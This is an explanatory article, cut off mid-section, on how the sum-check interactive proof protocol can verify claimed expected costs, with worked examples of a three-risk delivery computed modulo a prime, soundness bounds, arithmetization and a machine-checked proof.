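# Checking an expected value with the sum-check protocol

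## Why is a claim about an expected cost hard to check?

The sum-check protocol checks a very long sum without adding it up. A party with a large computer claims that the sum comes to a certain total. A second party, who has a small computer and no reason to trust the first, asks a short series of random questions and then accepts or rejects the claim. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, by Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, introduced the protocol in 1990. It belongs to theoretical computer science, but many practical claims, including those about expected costs, have the form of a very long sum.

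Take a plan whose outcome depends on n uncertain facts, each of them either true or false. One complete setting of all n facts is a scenario. Every scenario has a probability and a cost, and the expected cost is the sum, over all scenarios, of probability times cost:

expected cost = Σ P(x) · C(x), where x runs over all 2^n scenarios.

For example, suppose a delivery faces three independent risks: a storm (x1, with probability 10%), a closed bridge (x2, 20%) and a sick driver (x3, 30%). The delivery fails, at a loss of 10,000 euros, when (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3) is true. Because x2 appears in both brackets, a closed bridge is enough to make the delivery fail. If the bridge is open, the delivery fails only when there is both a storm and a sick driver.

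| Storm | Bridge closed | Driver sick | Probability | Delivery | Probability × loss (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.504 | arrives | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 0.216 | arrives | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 0.126 | fails | 1,260 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.054 | fails | 540 |
| yes | no | no | 0.056 | arrives | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.024 | fails | 240 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.014 | fails | 140 |
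| yes | yes | yes | 0.006 | fails | 60 |

Five of the eight scenarios fail. Their probabilities add up to 0.224, and the expected loss is 2,240 euros. Anyone who doubts the figure can redo the table in a few minutes.

With 100 yes-or-no risks, the table has 2^100 rows, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A machine processing a billion billion rows a second would need about 40,000 years, and each additional risk doubles the time.

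But the number of rows does not by itself make the total hard to find. If each of the 100 risks carried its own separate loss, and the losses added up, the expected total would be a sum of 100 products. The delivery also has a shortcut. Either the bridge is closed, or it is open and both other things go wrong, so the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.224. The total becomes hard to find when the cost depends on combinations of facts, through a long formula whose brackets share variables, and nobody can find such a shortcut.

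Many hard questions have answers that are easy to check once found. For example, to show that the delivery can fail, the claimant points to the scenario in which only the bridge is closed, and the doubter puts it into the formula. With 100 variables and a thousand brackets, finding a failing scenario may take a very long time, but whoever finds one can write it down in 100 bits. Computer scientists call such evidence a witness or a certificate. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

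A single scenario proves only a minimum for a total. The scenario with only the bridge closed proves that the expected loss is at least 1,260 euros, which is that scenario's share. Adding the scenario with a closed bridge and a sick driver raises the proven minimum to 1,800. Only the full list of failing scenarios reaches 2,240, and the doubter must still check that the other three scenarios are harmless, because otherwise the true total would be higher. With 100 risks at even odds, a list of a billion scenarios would cover less than one part in 10^21 of the probability.

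Nobody has ruled out a cleverer kind of written proof, but there is good reason to doubt that one exists. If every true claim of the form "the expected loss is zero" had a short certificate, then every formula with no satisfying assignment would have a short certificate of that fact. Most complexity theorists expect that no such general scheme exists. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) describe this kind of sum only as something "we do not know how to prove succinctly using a classical proof".

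### Counting, and the evaluation of plans

A problem in NP is to decide whether a witness exists, while the corresponding problem in the class #P (read "sharp P") is to count the witnesses. *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* (Valiant, 1979) defined #P using an imaginary machine that follows all branches of a computation and then "magically" prints the number of branches that accept. *Complexity of counting*, a draft textbook chapter from Princeton University, gives an equivalent definition without this machine. A function f is in #P if there is a polynomial-time checking program such that f(x) is the number of strings y, of length at most polynomial in the length of x, that the program accepts together with x. In the delivery example, x is the failure formula, y is a scenario, and f(x) is 5.

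Computing expected costs includes such counting as a special case. If storm, bridge and driver each had probability 1/2, every scenario would have probability 1/8, and the probability of failure would be 5/8, which is the number of failing scenarios divided by 8. A method for computing expected costs can therefore also be used to count. The Princeton chapter gives a similar example from network design, in which each of a network's n nodes fails with probability 1/2. The probability that a path from the first node to the last survives is then the number of subnetworks containing such a path, divided by 2^n.

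The calculation is similar when the probabilities are uneven. We can model them by rolling one ten-sided die for each of the three facts. A 1 on the first die means a storm; a 1 or 2 on the second means a closed bridge; and a 1, 2 or 3 on the third means a sick driver. Of the 1,000 equally likely rolls, 224 lead to a failure. The expected loss is that count times 10 euros, or 2,240 euros.

A problem is #P-complete if it lies in #P and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in #P. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is #P-complete. Valiant noted that this holds even for formulas without any "not" and with only two variables in each bracket, and the delivery formula is of this type. Finding a single satisfying assignment is already hard for a general formula, but it is easy for the delivery formula because the scenario in which everything goes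 wrong is a failing one. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from the counting, and it is present even in cost models this simple.

Complexity theorists often prefer yes-or-no questions, and the class PP, for "probabilistic polynomial time", is the yes-or-no counterpart of #P. Its questions have the form "do more than half of the candidates pass a given polynomial-time check?" The standard example is MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether more than half of the assignments satisfy a formula. Someone who can get answers for any threshold, not only one half, can find the exact count by repeatedly halving the range. Ten such answers are enough to single out 224 among the numbers from 0 to 1,000. Adding dummy candidates that always pass or always fail turns any other threshold into one half. PP problems therefore all have polynomial-time algorithms if and only if #P problems do.

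Real plans have several steps, and the outcome of each may depend on chance. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) proves that deciding whether a given plan reaches its goal with a probability above a given threshold is PP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in PP. The theorem covers propositional domains, in which a state is a setting of yes-or-no propositions. Each action has one decision tree per proposition, whose leaves give the probability that the proposition is true after the action. A short description can therefore represent exponentially many states. The plan must be no longer than the description of the domain, and it must be either a fixed sequence of actions or a plan with branches but no loops.

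Their example is building a sand castle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2, and building succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Someone who digs twice and then builds has a moat with probability 3/4, and so succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. In general, the value of a plan is the sum of the probabilities of all courses of events that end in the goal, so it is a sum over cases, like the expected loss.

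To prove hardness, Littman and colleagues turn any formula into a domain with a single action. The action tosses a fair coin for each variable, evaluates the brackets, and makes the proposition "satisfied" true if every bracket holds. The one-action plan succeeds with probability above 1/2 exactly when most assignments satisfy the formula, so even a plan with one step can be hard to evaluate.

The difficulty depends largely on how the domain is described. If the description lists every state explicitly, the same kinds of plan can be evaluated well within polynomial time, but for n propositions that list has 2^n entries. Evaluating plans with loops in propositional domains is harder still. It is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk,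 2013) shows that the PP result for loop-free plans also holds when a circuit of logic gates computes the probabilities. These are all worst-case results, and many particular plans are easy to evaluate.

The theorem is about the probability of reaching a goal, whereas the claims here are about costs. For a single fixed loss, we only need to multiply the probability of failure by the loss, here 10,000 euros. When rewards or costs build up over many steps and a constant discount factor makes later ones count for less, Littman and colleagues use an argument by Anne Condon. It rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and replaces each with a proportionate chance of jumping straight to an added goal state. They note that propositional domains may need discount factors exponentially close to one for the two formulations to match.

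### Prover and verifier

Someone who doubts a total but cannot recompute it, and cannot be shown a witness for it, can still ask questions about it. An interactive proof formalizes this exchange between a prover and a verifier. The prover, who is powerful but untrusted, claims a total and answers questions about it. The verifier, who is limited to polynomial time, asks random questions and then accepts or rejects the claim. The dispute is only about whether the stated total follows arithmetically from the stated probabilities and losses.

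Lecture notes from Georgetown University define two conditions for an interactive proof, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that some way of answering convinces the verifier of a true claim with high probability. In the sum-check protocol, an honest prover always succeeds. Soundness means that no way of answering often convinces the verifier of a false claim. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted. By convention it can be as large as 1/3, but repetition reduces it quickly. If true claims always pass, the verifier can run the whole exchange 20 times with fresh random questions and accept only if the claim passes every run. The probability of accepting a false claim is then below one in three billion.

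The soundness condition holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, so it requires no assumption about the prover's skill or resources. The probability is over the verifier's random choices. A soundness error of 1/3 means that the verifier rejects each false claim, however carefully chosen, with probability at least 2/3, not that a third of all accepted claims are false.

Both the conversation and the randomness matter. If the verifier tossed no coins, the prover could predict every question and write down the whole exchange in advance, and that transcript would be an ordinary NP witness. If the verifier tossed coins but the prover sent just one message beforehand, the verifier could probably check nothing beyond NP, though nobody has proved this. With both conversation and randomness, the verifier can check much more. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues announced an early result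 in *The Polynomial-Time Hierarchy has Interactive Proofs*, stating that every yes-or-no question has an interactive proof if a randomised polynomial-time program could settle it using a #P counter. This covers all of PP, including the evaluation of loop-free plans.

### Arithmetic modulo a prime

The verifier asks about polynomials, because every formula like the delivery's has a polynomial that agrees with it on all scenarios. The two parties calculate with these polynomials in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and replace each result with its remainder after division by p. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1. Dividing by 3 is therefore the same as multiplying by 5, so 2/3 = 2 × 5 = 3. Numbers stay below p and never need rounding. However, the prime must be larger than any total in dispute. Modulo 7, the expected loss on the delivery would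 look like zero, because 2,240 is a multiple of 7.

The protocol depends on one fact about such fields: a non-zero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. The degree is the highest power of the variable, and a root is a value at which the polynomial is zero. For example, modulo 7, x² − 2 has only the roots 3 and 4 (9 − 2 = 7 and 16 − 2 = 14). Each root r lets us divide out a factor (x − r), which lowers the degree by one, so this can happen at most d times. The argument needs a prime modulus, which ensures that a product is zero only if one of its factors is. Modulo 6, the product 2 × 3 is zero, and x² + x has four roots (0, 2, 3 and 5) even though its degree is 2.

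Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, since each such point is a root of their difference. For example, 3x + 1 and 5x + 4 agree modulo 7 only at x = 2. If a prover substitutes one for the other, a verifier who compares their values at a random one of the seven points will detect the swap with probability 6/7. The check is weak over such a small field. Modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at a random point with probability less than one in 10^18, and the verifier still checks only one point.

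## How does the sum-check protocol work, and why is a false total caught?

The sum-check protocol starts from a polynomial g in n variables and a claim about its total over all scenarios:

H = Σ g(x), where x runs over all 2^n settings of x1, …, xn to 0 or 1.

Both parties know g, and both calculate modulo a prime p. For the delivery they can use

g(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(x2 + x3 − x2x3).

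Each bracket is 1 if at least one of its two variables is 1, and 0 otherwise. The polynomial is therefore 1 in the five failing scenarios and 0 in the other three, so H is 5. H counts the failing scenarios and leaves out the probabilities and the loss.

A verifier who cannot add up all the scenarios could check the total by halves, but with many variables this can miss a false total almost every time. The prover states one total for the scenarios without a storm (2) and one for the scenarios with a storm (3). The verifier checks that they add up to the claimed total H, tosses a coin to choose a half, and asks the prover to split that half by the next variable. They repeat this until one scenario is left, which the verifier can evaluate alone. If H is false, at least one of the two halves must be false too. But a prover who falsely claims 6 can put the whole error into one half at every split,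 so the verifier finds it only if every coin toss picks the false half. The chance of that is 1 in 8 with three variables and 1 in 2^100 with 100 variables, no better than checking one random scenario.

*The Sum-Check Protocol* (Kalai, 2025) uses this scheme to explain why polynomials help. In the real protocol, the verifier picks one of p field elements instead of one of two halves. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few of those elements, so an error in either half shows up at almost all of them.

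### The rounds

In the first round the prover leaves x1 open and adds up g over all settings of the other variables. The result is a polynomial in one variable, the round polynomial:

s1(X) = Σ g(X, x2, …, xn), where x2, …, xn run over 0 and 1.

The prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier tests that the degree of s1 does not exceed the degree of g in x1 and that s1(0) + s1(1) equals H. An honest prover passes the second test because s1(0) is the total over the scenarios with x1 = 0, and s1(1) is the total over those with x1 = 1. If either test fails, the verifier rejects. Otherwise the verifier picks a random field element r1, the challenge, and sends it to the prover.

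A new claim now takes the place of the old one: s1(r1) is the sum of g(r1, x2, …, xn) over all settings of x2 to xn. It has the same form as the original claim but one variable fewer, so the two parties can treat it in the same way. By round 40, for example, the first 39 variables have their random values, and the prover sends

s40(X) = Σ g(r1, …, r39, X, x41, …, xn).

The verifier checks the degree, checks that s40(0) + s40(1) equals the current claim s39(r39), picks r40, and takes s40(r40) as the next claim.

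After round n, every variable has a value and no sum remains. The last claim is that sn(rn) equals g(r1, …, rn). The verifier evaluates g at that point without the prover's help and accepts only if the two numbers agree. Because g is a polynomial, it has a value at this point even though the point is almost never a scenario (a storm either happens or doesn't, so it cannot have the value 10).

Here is the whole exchange for the delivery, modulo 101, with the challenges 10, 3 and 7.

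In round 1, the prover sends X + 2. The 2 comes from the cases where the bridge is closed (x2 = 1), because both brackets are then 1 for any X and for both values of x3. The X comes from the cases where the bridge is open (x2 = 0), because g reduces to X · x3, which sums to X over the two values of x3. The values of X + 2 at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, as required. At the challenge 10, its value is 12.

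**Round 2.** With x1 = 10, the first bracket becomes 10 − 9X. The second bracket is X when x3 = 0 and 1 when x3 = 1, so the prover sends (10 − 9X)(X + 1). Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 2, which sum to 12. At the challenge 3, its value is −17 × 4 = −68, which is 33 modulo 101.

**Round 3.** The first bracket is now −17 and the second is 3 − 2X, so the prover sends 34X − 51. Its values at 0 and 1 are −51 and −17, which add up to −68, or 33 again modulo 101. At the challenge 7, its value is 187, or 86 modulo 101.

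**Last check.** The verifier computes g(10, 3, 7) = (−17) × (−11) = 187 = 86 and accepts.

### A prover who claims 6

Suppose the prover falsely claims that six scenarios fail. Sending the true round polynomial X + 2 would expose the error, because its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5. The prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 2X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 4. This polynomial differs from the true one by X, which is zero only at 0. If the challenge is 0, both polynomials have the value 2, so the new claim is true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on and have the false total accepted. Any of the other 100 challenges leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. For example, if the challenge is 10, the prover has to defend the value 22, but the true value is 12.

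| Step | Honest prover | Lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 5 | 6 |
| Round 1 polynomial | X + 2 | 2X + 2 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Value at challenge 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Round 2 polynomial | −9X² + X + 10 | −19X² + 21X + 10 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 12 = 22 |
| Value at challenge 3 | 33 | 3 |
| Round 3 polynomial | 34X − 51 | 4X − 51 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 50 + 84 = 33 | 50 + 54 = 3 |
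| Value at challenge 7 | 86 | 78 |
| g(10, 3, 7) | 86, accept | 86, reject |

The liar in the table uses the best possible strategy. In round 2 the degree limit is 2, so a false polynomial can agree with the true one at most at two points, and the liar's agrees at 0 and 2. In round 3 the limit is 1, and the two polynomials agree only at 0. The challenges 10, 3 and 7 miss all of these points, so the liar reaches the last check with 78 instead of the correct value, 86.

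Every test before the last one passed. Until then the verifier only compares the prover's messages with one another, and a prover can keep them consistent even if they don't match g. MIT's notes give a smaller example, for x1 + x2 modulo 7. The prover states the correct total, 4, and answers the first round honestly, but after the challenge 5 it sends 4X instead of X + 5. The values at 0 and 1 still add up to 4. At the next challenge, 3, the false polynomial gives 5 while the true value is 1, so the verifier rejects. A rejection is therefore evidence that the prover broke the rules somewhere, but it doesn't prove that the total was wrong.

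The prover must also send each polynomial before learning the challenge. A prover who knew that the challenge would be 10 could claim 6 and send 86X + 61. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 61 and 46, which add up to 6, and its value at 10 is 12, the same as the true polynomial's. The prover could then answer honestly to the end, and the false claim would go undetected. Once the polynomial has arrived, the verifier can announce the challenge publicly. The verifier sends only random numbers and keeps no secrets, so the protocol is called "public-coin".

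The verifier also needs the degree test, because without it a prover could send X + 3 − (X − 1)^100. Modulo 101, the hundredth power of any non-zero number is 1, so this polynomial equals X + 2 everywhere except at 1, where it is 4 instead of 3. It passes the test for a total of 6, and 100 of the 101 possible challenges would lead the verifier to accept that false total. The verifier can enforce the degree limit by fixing how many numbers each message may contain. ZKProof, a community of researchers working on cryptographic proofs, explains in an introduction to the protocol that a polynomial of degree 2 takes three numbers, either its coefficients or its values at three agreed points.

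### Why no strategy does much better

Let d be the highest degree of g in any single variable, and let |F| be the number of elements in the field, which is p here. If H is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most nd/|F|, whatever the prover does.

The protocol starts with the claimed total, and each round replaces the current claim with a new one. The verifier checks the last claim directly. If the original claim is false and the verifier still accepts, the last claim must be true, so some round must have replaced a false claim with a true one.

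Suppose a round starts with a false claim, one that differs from the real sum. The true round polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the real sum, so it would fail the verifier's test. To pass, the prover must send a different polynomial, which the degree test limits to degree at most d. The next claim is true only if the two polynomials agree at the challenge. They agree at no more than d field elements, and the verifier draws the challenge after receiving the polynomial, so this happens with probability at most d/|F|. It could happen in any of the n rounds, so the probability that it happens at least once is at most nd/|F|.

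This argument holds regardless of the size of the error, so a prover whose total is off by one has no better guarantee of escaping detection than one whose total is off by a million. Spreading the deception over several rounds or spending unlimited computing time on the next message doesn't help either, because a false claim can survive only if the verifier's random draw happens to favor the prover.

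For the delivery, n is 3 and d is 2, so the bound is 6/101, or 5.9%. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives a slightly sharper bound by adding up the degrees of the individual variables. Storm and driver each appear in one bracket and have degree 1, while the bridge appears in both and has degree 2. The sum is 4, so the bound falls to 4/101, or 3.96%. The liar in the table fails only if all three challenges are unlucky for the prover, which has probability (100/101) × (99/101) × (100/101), so it succeeds 3.91% of the time, very close to the bound.

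### What the exchange costs

An error of 4% is too high for most purposes, but 101 is a tiny prime. The error is inversely proportional to the size of the field, so adding ten bits to the prime makes the error about a thousand times smaller. With 100 variables, degree 3 in each, and the prime 2^127 − 1 (about 1.7 × 10^38), the soundness error is at most 300/(1.7 × 10^38), or about 2 in 10^36.

A polynomial of degree 3 has four coefficients, so over 100 rounds the prover sends 400 field elements. Each fits into 16 bytes, for a total of 6.4 kilobytes. The prover could send a quarter less, because the verifier knows what the values at 0 and 1 must add up to and can work out the fourth coefficient from the other three. The test of the sum then always passes, and any error carries over into the next claim. The verifier sends 99 challenges, or 1.6 kilobytes, because the prover doesn't need the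 challenge from the last round.

The verifier needs fair random numbers below a prime, but computers usually produce random bits, and no odd prime is a power of two. Lund and colleagues therefore have the verifier draw a number below the next power of two and draw again if it is too large. For the prime 2^127 − 1, the verifier draws 127 bits and redraws only if all of them are ones.

The verifier does little arithmetic. In each round it adds up the polynomial's coefficients to get the value at 1, adds the value at 0, and evaluates the polynomial at the challenge. For degree 3 this takes three multiplications and seven additions, so the 100 rounds take 300 multiplications and 700 additions. The verifier also evaluates g once, whereas adding up the table would take 2^100 evaluations. Georgetown University's *Lecture 4* shows that in general the verifier's running time grows in proportion to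 nd, plus the time needed to evaluate g at one point. The verifier saves time only if that one evaluation is fast. The prover may still have to work through all 2^n scenarios.

### From matrices to formulas

The protocol originally checked the permanent of a square matrix, which is the sum of all products that take exactly one entry from each row and each column. If a table of zeros and ones records which of N boys and N girls would dance with each other, its permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone with a willing partner. Computing the permanent is #P-complete, so a protocol that checks permanents can be used to check the answer to any counting problem in #P.

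Lund and colleagues reduce a claim about the permanent of an N × N matrix to claims about the permanents of N smaller matrices, each obtained by deleting the first row and one column. To avoid following up every claim, the verifier combines them two at a time. For two matrices C and D of the same size, the permanent of C + X(D − C) is a low-degree polynomial in X that equals the permanent of C at X = 0 and the permanent of D at X = 1. The prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier checks those two values, then picks a random X to replace the two claims with a claim about one matrix. Repeating this process eventually leaves a matrix with a single entry. The error is less than N³/p, and the proof, like the one above, considers the first step at which a false claim could turn into a true one.

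The result surprised theoretical computer scientists, who, as Lund and colleagues recall, had generally believed that interactive proofs could establish little more than NP. In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Babai describes how quickly that view changed. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan announced by e-mail that the permanent has an interactive proof with several provers who cannot talk to each other. Lance Fortnow kept asking whether one prover would be enough, and on 11 December the group in Chicago had the protocol, which they announced by e-mail two days later. On 26 December Adi Shamir announced, in a message with the subject line "IP=PSPACE", that the yes-or-no questions with interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory.

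The version with a sum over zeros and ones appeared in between. According to Babai, it was immediately clear that going through the permanent was unnecessary, because a formula can be turned directly into a polynomial, and the same kind of exchange then verifies how many satisfying assignments the formula has. Lund and colleagues credit this version to Babai and Fortnow and to Shamir.

Nobody has found a way to reduce the protocol to a fixed number of rounds. For the permanent, the original protocol takes a number of rounds proportional to N², and a suggestion by Babai reduces this to about N. If a protocol for the permanent needed only a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial-time hierarchy, an infinite series of complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to one of its lowest levels. Most theorists think this is unlikely. The 100 rounds in the example above are therefore probably not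 just the result of clumsy design, at least if soundness must hold against provers with unlimited computing power.

### A machine-checked proof

The soundness argument takes half a page, but Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, thought it needed further confirmation because published analyses of related protocols have repeatedly contained errors. One proof system was insecure because its public setup contained extra information, a flaw that affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. Another published description left certain values out of a hash computation, and several implementations inherited the vulnerability.

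The protocol and its proof have been written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small, well-tested core program checks every logical step. The resulting theorem confirms that true claims always pass and that the soundness error is at most n · deg(g)/|F|. The proof is by induction on the number of variables. If the initial claim is false, the first challenge makes the remaining claim true with probability at most deg(g)/|F|. Otherwise, the rest of the run is a sum-check of a false claim with one fewer variable.

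The degree in this theorem is the total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any one term. For the delivery polynomial it is 4, because multiplying out the brackets gives the term x1x2²x3. The machine-checked bound for the worked example is therefore 12/101, or 11.9%, three times the bound from summing the individual degrees. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues note that using the largest degree in a single variable would tighten the bound. With a large prime, the difference hardly matters. For 100 variables of degree 3, the total degree is at most 300, and the error is still below 2 in 10^34.

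Writing the proof for a machine to check exposed a gap in how the argument is usually presented, though no flaw in the protocol. Textbook proofs treat each round as removing exactly one variable, but a round can remove more. For example, if g is x1x2 and the challenge for x1 is 0, x2 disappears too. An early attempt to follow the textbook proof needed assumptions about polynomials that are false for the standard way of representing them. The finished proof instead works through a fixed list of variables, whether or not they still occur in the polynomial.

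The proof also works when the variables range over any non-empty set of field elements, not just 0 and 1. Most of the argument uses only a few properties of polynomials, above all the limit on how many points two different polynomials can agree at. The same argument can be used for related protocols over other algebraic structures once someone has shown that these properties hold there.

The Isabelle formalization does not cover the larger proof systems built on sum-check. Its theorems are about a mathematical description of the protocol, so a program that tests the wrong degree or draws predictable challenges could still accept false totals. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues left a verified implementation to future work, though they expected that Isabelle's code generator could produce one with little extra effort.

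## How is an expected cost turned into a sum the protocol can check?

The polynomial g in the worked example counts failing scenarios, so its total of 5 doesn't account for how likely each one is. To check the expected loss of 2,240 euros, the two parties need a polynomial that weights each scenario's loss by its probability. They also need a way to turn any cost model into a polynomial, because few models can be written in two brackets as this one can. Both steps follow fixed rules, so the verifier can construct the polynomial without trusting the prover.

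Computer scientists call the translation from logic to polynomials arithmetization. *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023), which describes a protocol for checking counts, lists the rules. "True" becomes 1, "false" becomes 0, and the logical operations become simple arithmetic:

| Logic | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| not y | 1 − y |
| y and z | yz |
| y or z | y + z − yz |

Each polynomial has the same value as its operation whenever y and z are 0 or 1. The rule for "or" follows from the other two. Since "y or z" is false only when both are false, its polynomial is 1 − (1 − y)(1 − z), which equals y + z − yz. Without the −yz term, the polynomial would equal 2 when both are true. For the delivery, this would give (x1 + x2)(x2 + x3), which adds up to 10 over the eight scenarios instead of 5.

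Multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees, and "not" doesn't change the degree. So the polynomial's degree in a variable is at most the number of times that variable occurs in the formula. If a formula contains a total of 10,000 occurrences of variables, the degrees add up to at most 10,000. With the prime 2^127 − 1, the soundness error is then less than one in 10^34.

### Long programs

Programs are harder to translate than formulas because they use intermediate results more than once. Suppose a cost depends on whether an odd number of 40 parts fail. A program can go through the parts and flip a bit t at every failure. For a part x, the new t is (t and not x) or (not t and x). The old t appears twice, so each step doubles the degree. After all 40 parts, the degree in x1 is 2^39, and the prover's first message would need about 550 billion coefficients.

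The remedy is to give each intermediate result a variable of its own. If a program consists of logic gates, each gate gets a new variable w and a factor that equals 1 when w is the gate's correct output and 0 when it isn't. For an "and" gate with inputs u and v, that factor is

w · uv + (1 − w)(1 − uv).

The other gates work the same way, with their own polynomial in place of uv. The new polynomial is the product of all these factors and the cost. In each scenario, exactly one setting of the gate variables matches every gate's output. Every other setting makes at least one factor zero and adds nothing, so the total doesn't change.

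The delivery has three gates: a = x1 or x2, b = x2 or x3, and c = a and b. Together with the three risks, the gates give six variables and 64 possible settings. Only eight settings are consistent, one for each scenario, and c is 1 in five of them. Summing c times the three factors over all 64 settings still gives 5.

The degree in a variable is now at most the number of factors that contain it. In the example with 40 parts, the running bit at each stage occurs only in the factor that defines it and the factor that uses it. The polynomial therefore has 79 variables and degree at most 2 in each, and the prover sends 79 short messages instead of one that is too long to send. If a result feeds hundreds of gates, the programmer can insert gates that copy it, so that no variable occurs in more than three factors.

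*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this device in a test of how well language models can act as provers. One of its sums has 160 input bits and 160 output bits, and each output bit must equal the "exclusive or" of three input bits. The factor that enforces this is a table of 16 entries, eight 1s and eight 0s. Of the 2^320 settings of these bits, only 2^160 contribute to the total, one for each setting of the inputs.

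The same idea works for programs that aren't written as gates. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) outlines the general construction, which comes from the Cook-Levin theorem of 1971. A run is recorded as a table with one row per step, and each row holds the complete state of the machine. A formula then requires that every cell holds one symbol, that the first row is the correct starting state, that each row follows from the one before, and that the run ends in acceptance. For a run of T steps, the formula's size is roughly T². Cook and Levin wanted to know whether an accepting table exists, so it didn't matter if there were several, but counting requires exactly one valid table per scenario. A program that makes no choices of its own meets this condition, because the scenario determines every step.

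Alexander Shen's 1992 method keeps the degree low without gate variables. Since x² equals x when x is 0 or 1, replacing a polynomial q(x) with the straight line through q(0) and q(1) doesn't change its value in any scenario. The verifier can check this replacement in one extra round. If the prover has claimed that the line has value v at a point r, the prover now sends q, and the verifier tests that (1 − r) · q(0) + r · q(1) equals v. The verifier then picks a fresh random point r′ and continues with the claim about q(r′).

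Both methods require extra rounds, about a million for a program with a million gates if every gate has its own variable. Protocols for circuits arranged in layers avoid most of these rounds.

So far the output has been a single bit. A program that computes an amount of money produces several output bits, w0, w1, w2 and so on. The cost polynomial is w0 + 2w1 + 4w2 + …, with each bit multiplied by its place value. Fourteen bits are enough for any whole number of euros up to 16,383. Adding polynomials doesn't add their degrees, so a cost with many output bits is no harder to check than a cost with one.

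### Adding the probabilities

For a single risk with probability p, the expression px + (1 − p)(1 − x) equals p if x is 1 and 1 − p if x is 0. If the risks are independent, the probability of a scenario is the product of these expressions:

P(x) = Π (p_i x_i + (1 − p_i)(1 − x_i)), where i runs over all n risks.

Multiplying the probability weight by the cost polynomial gives a polynomial whose values sum to the expected cost. Gate variables get no probability weight because the scenario determines their values.

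The protocol works with whole numbers, so the parties multiply each of the delivery's probabilities by ten. The factor for the storm becomes x1 + 9(1 − x1), or 9 − 8x1. The bridge contributes 8 − 6x2 and the driver 7 − 4x3, so the weighted polynomial is

G(x1, x2, x3) = (9 − 8x1)(8 − 6x2)(7 − 4x3) · g(x1, x2, x3).

In the scenario where only the bridge is closed, G is 9 × 2 × 7 × 1 = 126, which matches the scenario's probability of 0.126. The total over all scenarios is 224 out of a possible 1,000, the same count as with the ten-sided dice. Each unit again stands for 10 euros. The weights raise the degree by one in every variable, to 2 for the storm, 3 for the bridge and 2 for the driver.

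The prime 101 from the worked example is now too small. The total of 224 equals 22 modulo 101, so a prover could claim 22 out of 1,000 and answer every question honestly. The verifier would then accept an expected loss of 220 euros, less than a tenth of the true figure. Repeating the exchange wouldn't help, because the claim is true modulo 101.

The prime must exceed any total in dispute. Here G would total 1,000 if every scenario failed, so the prime must be above 1,000 and the verifier must reject any claim larger than 1,000. The next prime is 1,009, which gives a soundness error of at most 7/1,009, or about 0.7%. The same rule applies to a plain count. In *Arithmetization in probabilistic proof systems*, Oded Goldreich (2024) uses a field with more than 2^n elements to check the number of satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables.

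Shu and colleagues don't need this rule, because they only test whether a prover can complete the protocol. They take all totals modulo 2^61 − 1, although one of their sums has 2^400 terms, each at least 1. An accepted answer in their tests therefore establishes the total's remainder but not its size, and the remainder alone would be useless for an expected cost.

Weighted totals can be very large. Suppose there are 100 risks, each with a probability in whole percent, and the cost can reach 10 million euros. Scaling every probability by 100 multiplies the total by 10^200, so the total can reach 10^207. The prime then needs 688 bits, and each number in the exchange takes 86 bytes instead of 16.

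The verifier can avoid these long numbers by drawing the prime at random after the prover has announced the total. A false total then looks correct only if the prime divides its difference from the true total. A difference below 10^207 has at most 11 prime factors of 61 bits, and there are about 2.7 × 10^16 primes of that length. The chance of drawing one of those factors is therefore less than one in 10^15, and this chance adds to the soundness error of the exchange itself.

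### Risks that depend on one another

Storms close bridges, so the delivery's first two risks are unlikely to be independent. A Bayesian network describes such dependence. It has an arrow from each fact to the facts it directly influences, and a table for each fact that lists its probability for every setting of the facts that directly influence it. The probability of a scenario is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

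Suppose the bridge closes with probability 65% in a storm and 15% otherwise. Its overall probability of closing is still 20%, because 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.2. In whole percent, the table for the bridge has four entries:

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| No storm | 85 | 15 |
| Storm | 35 | 65 |

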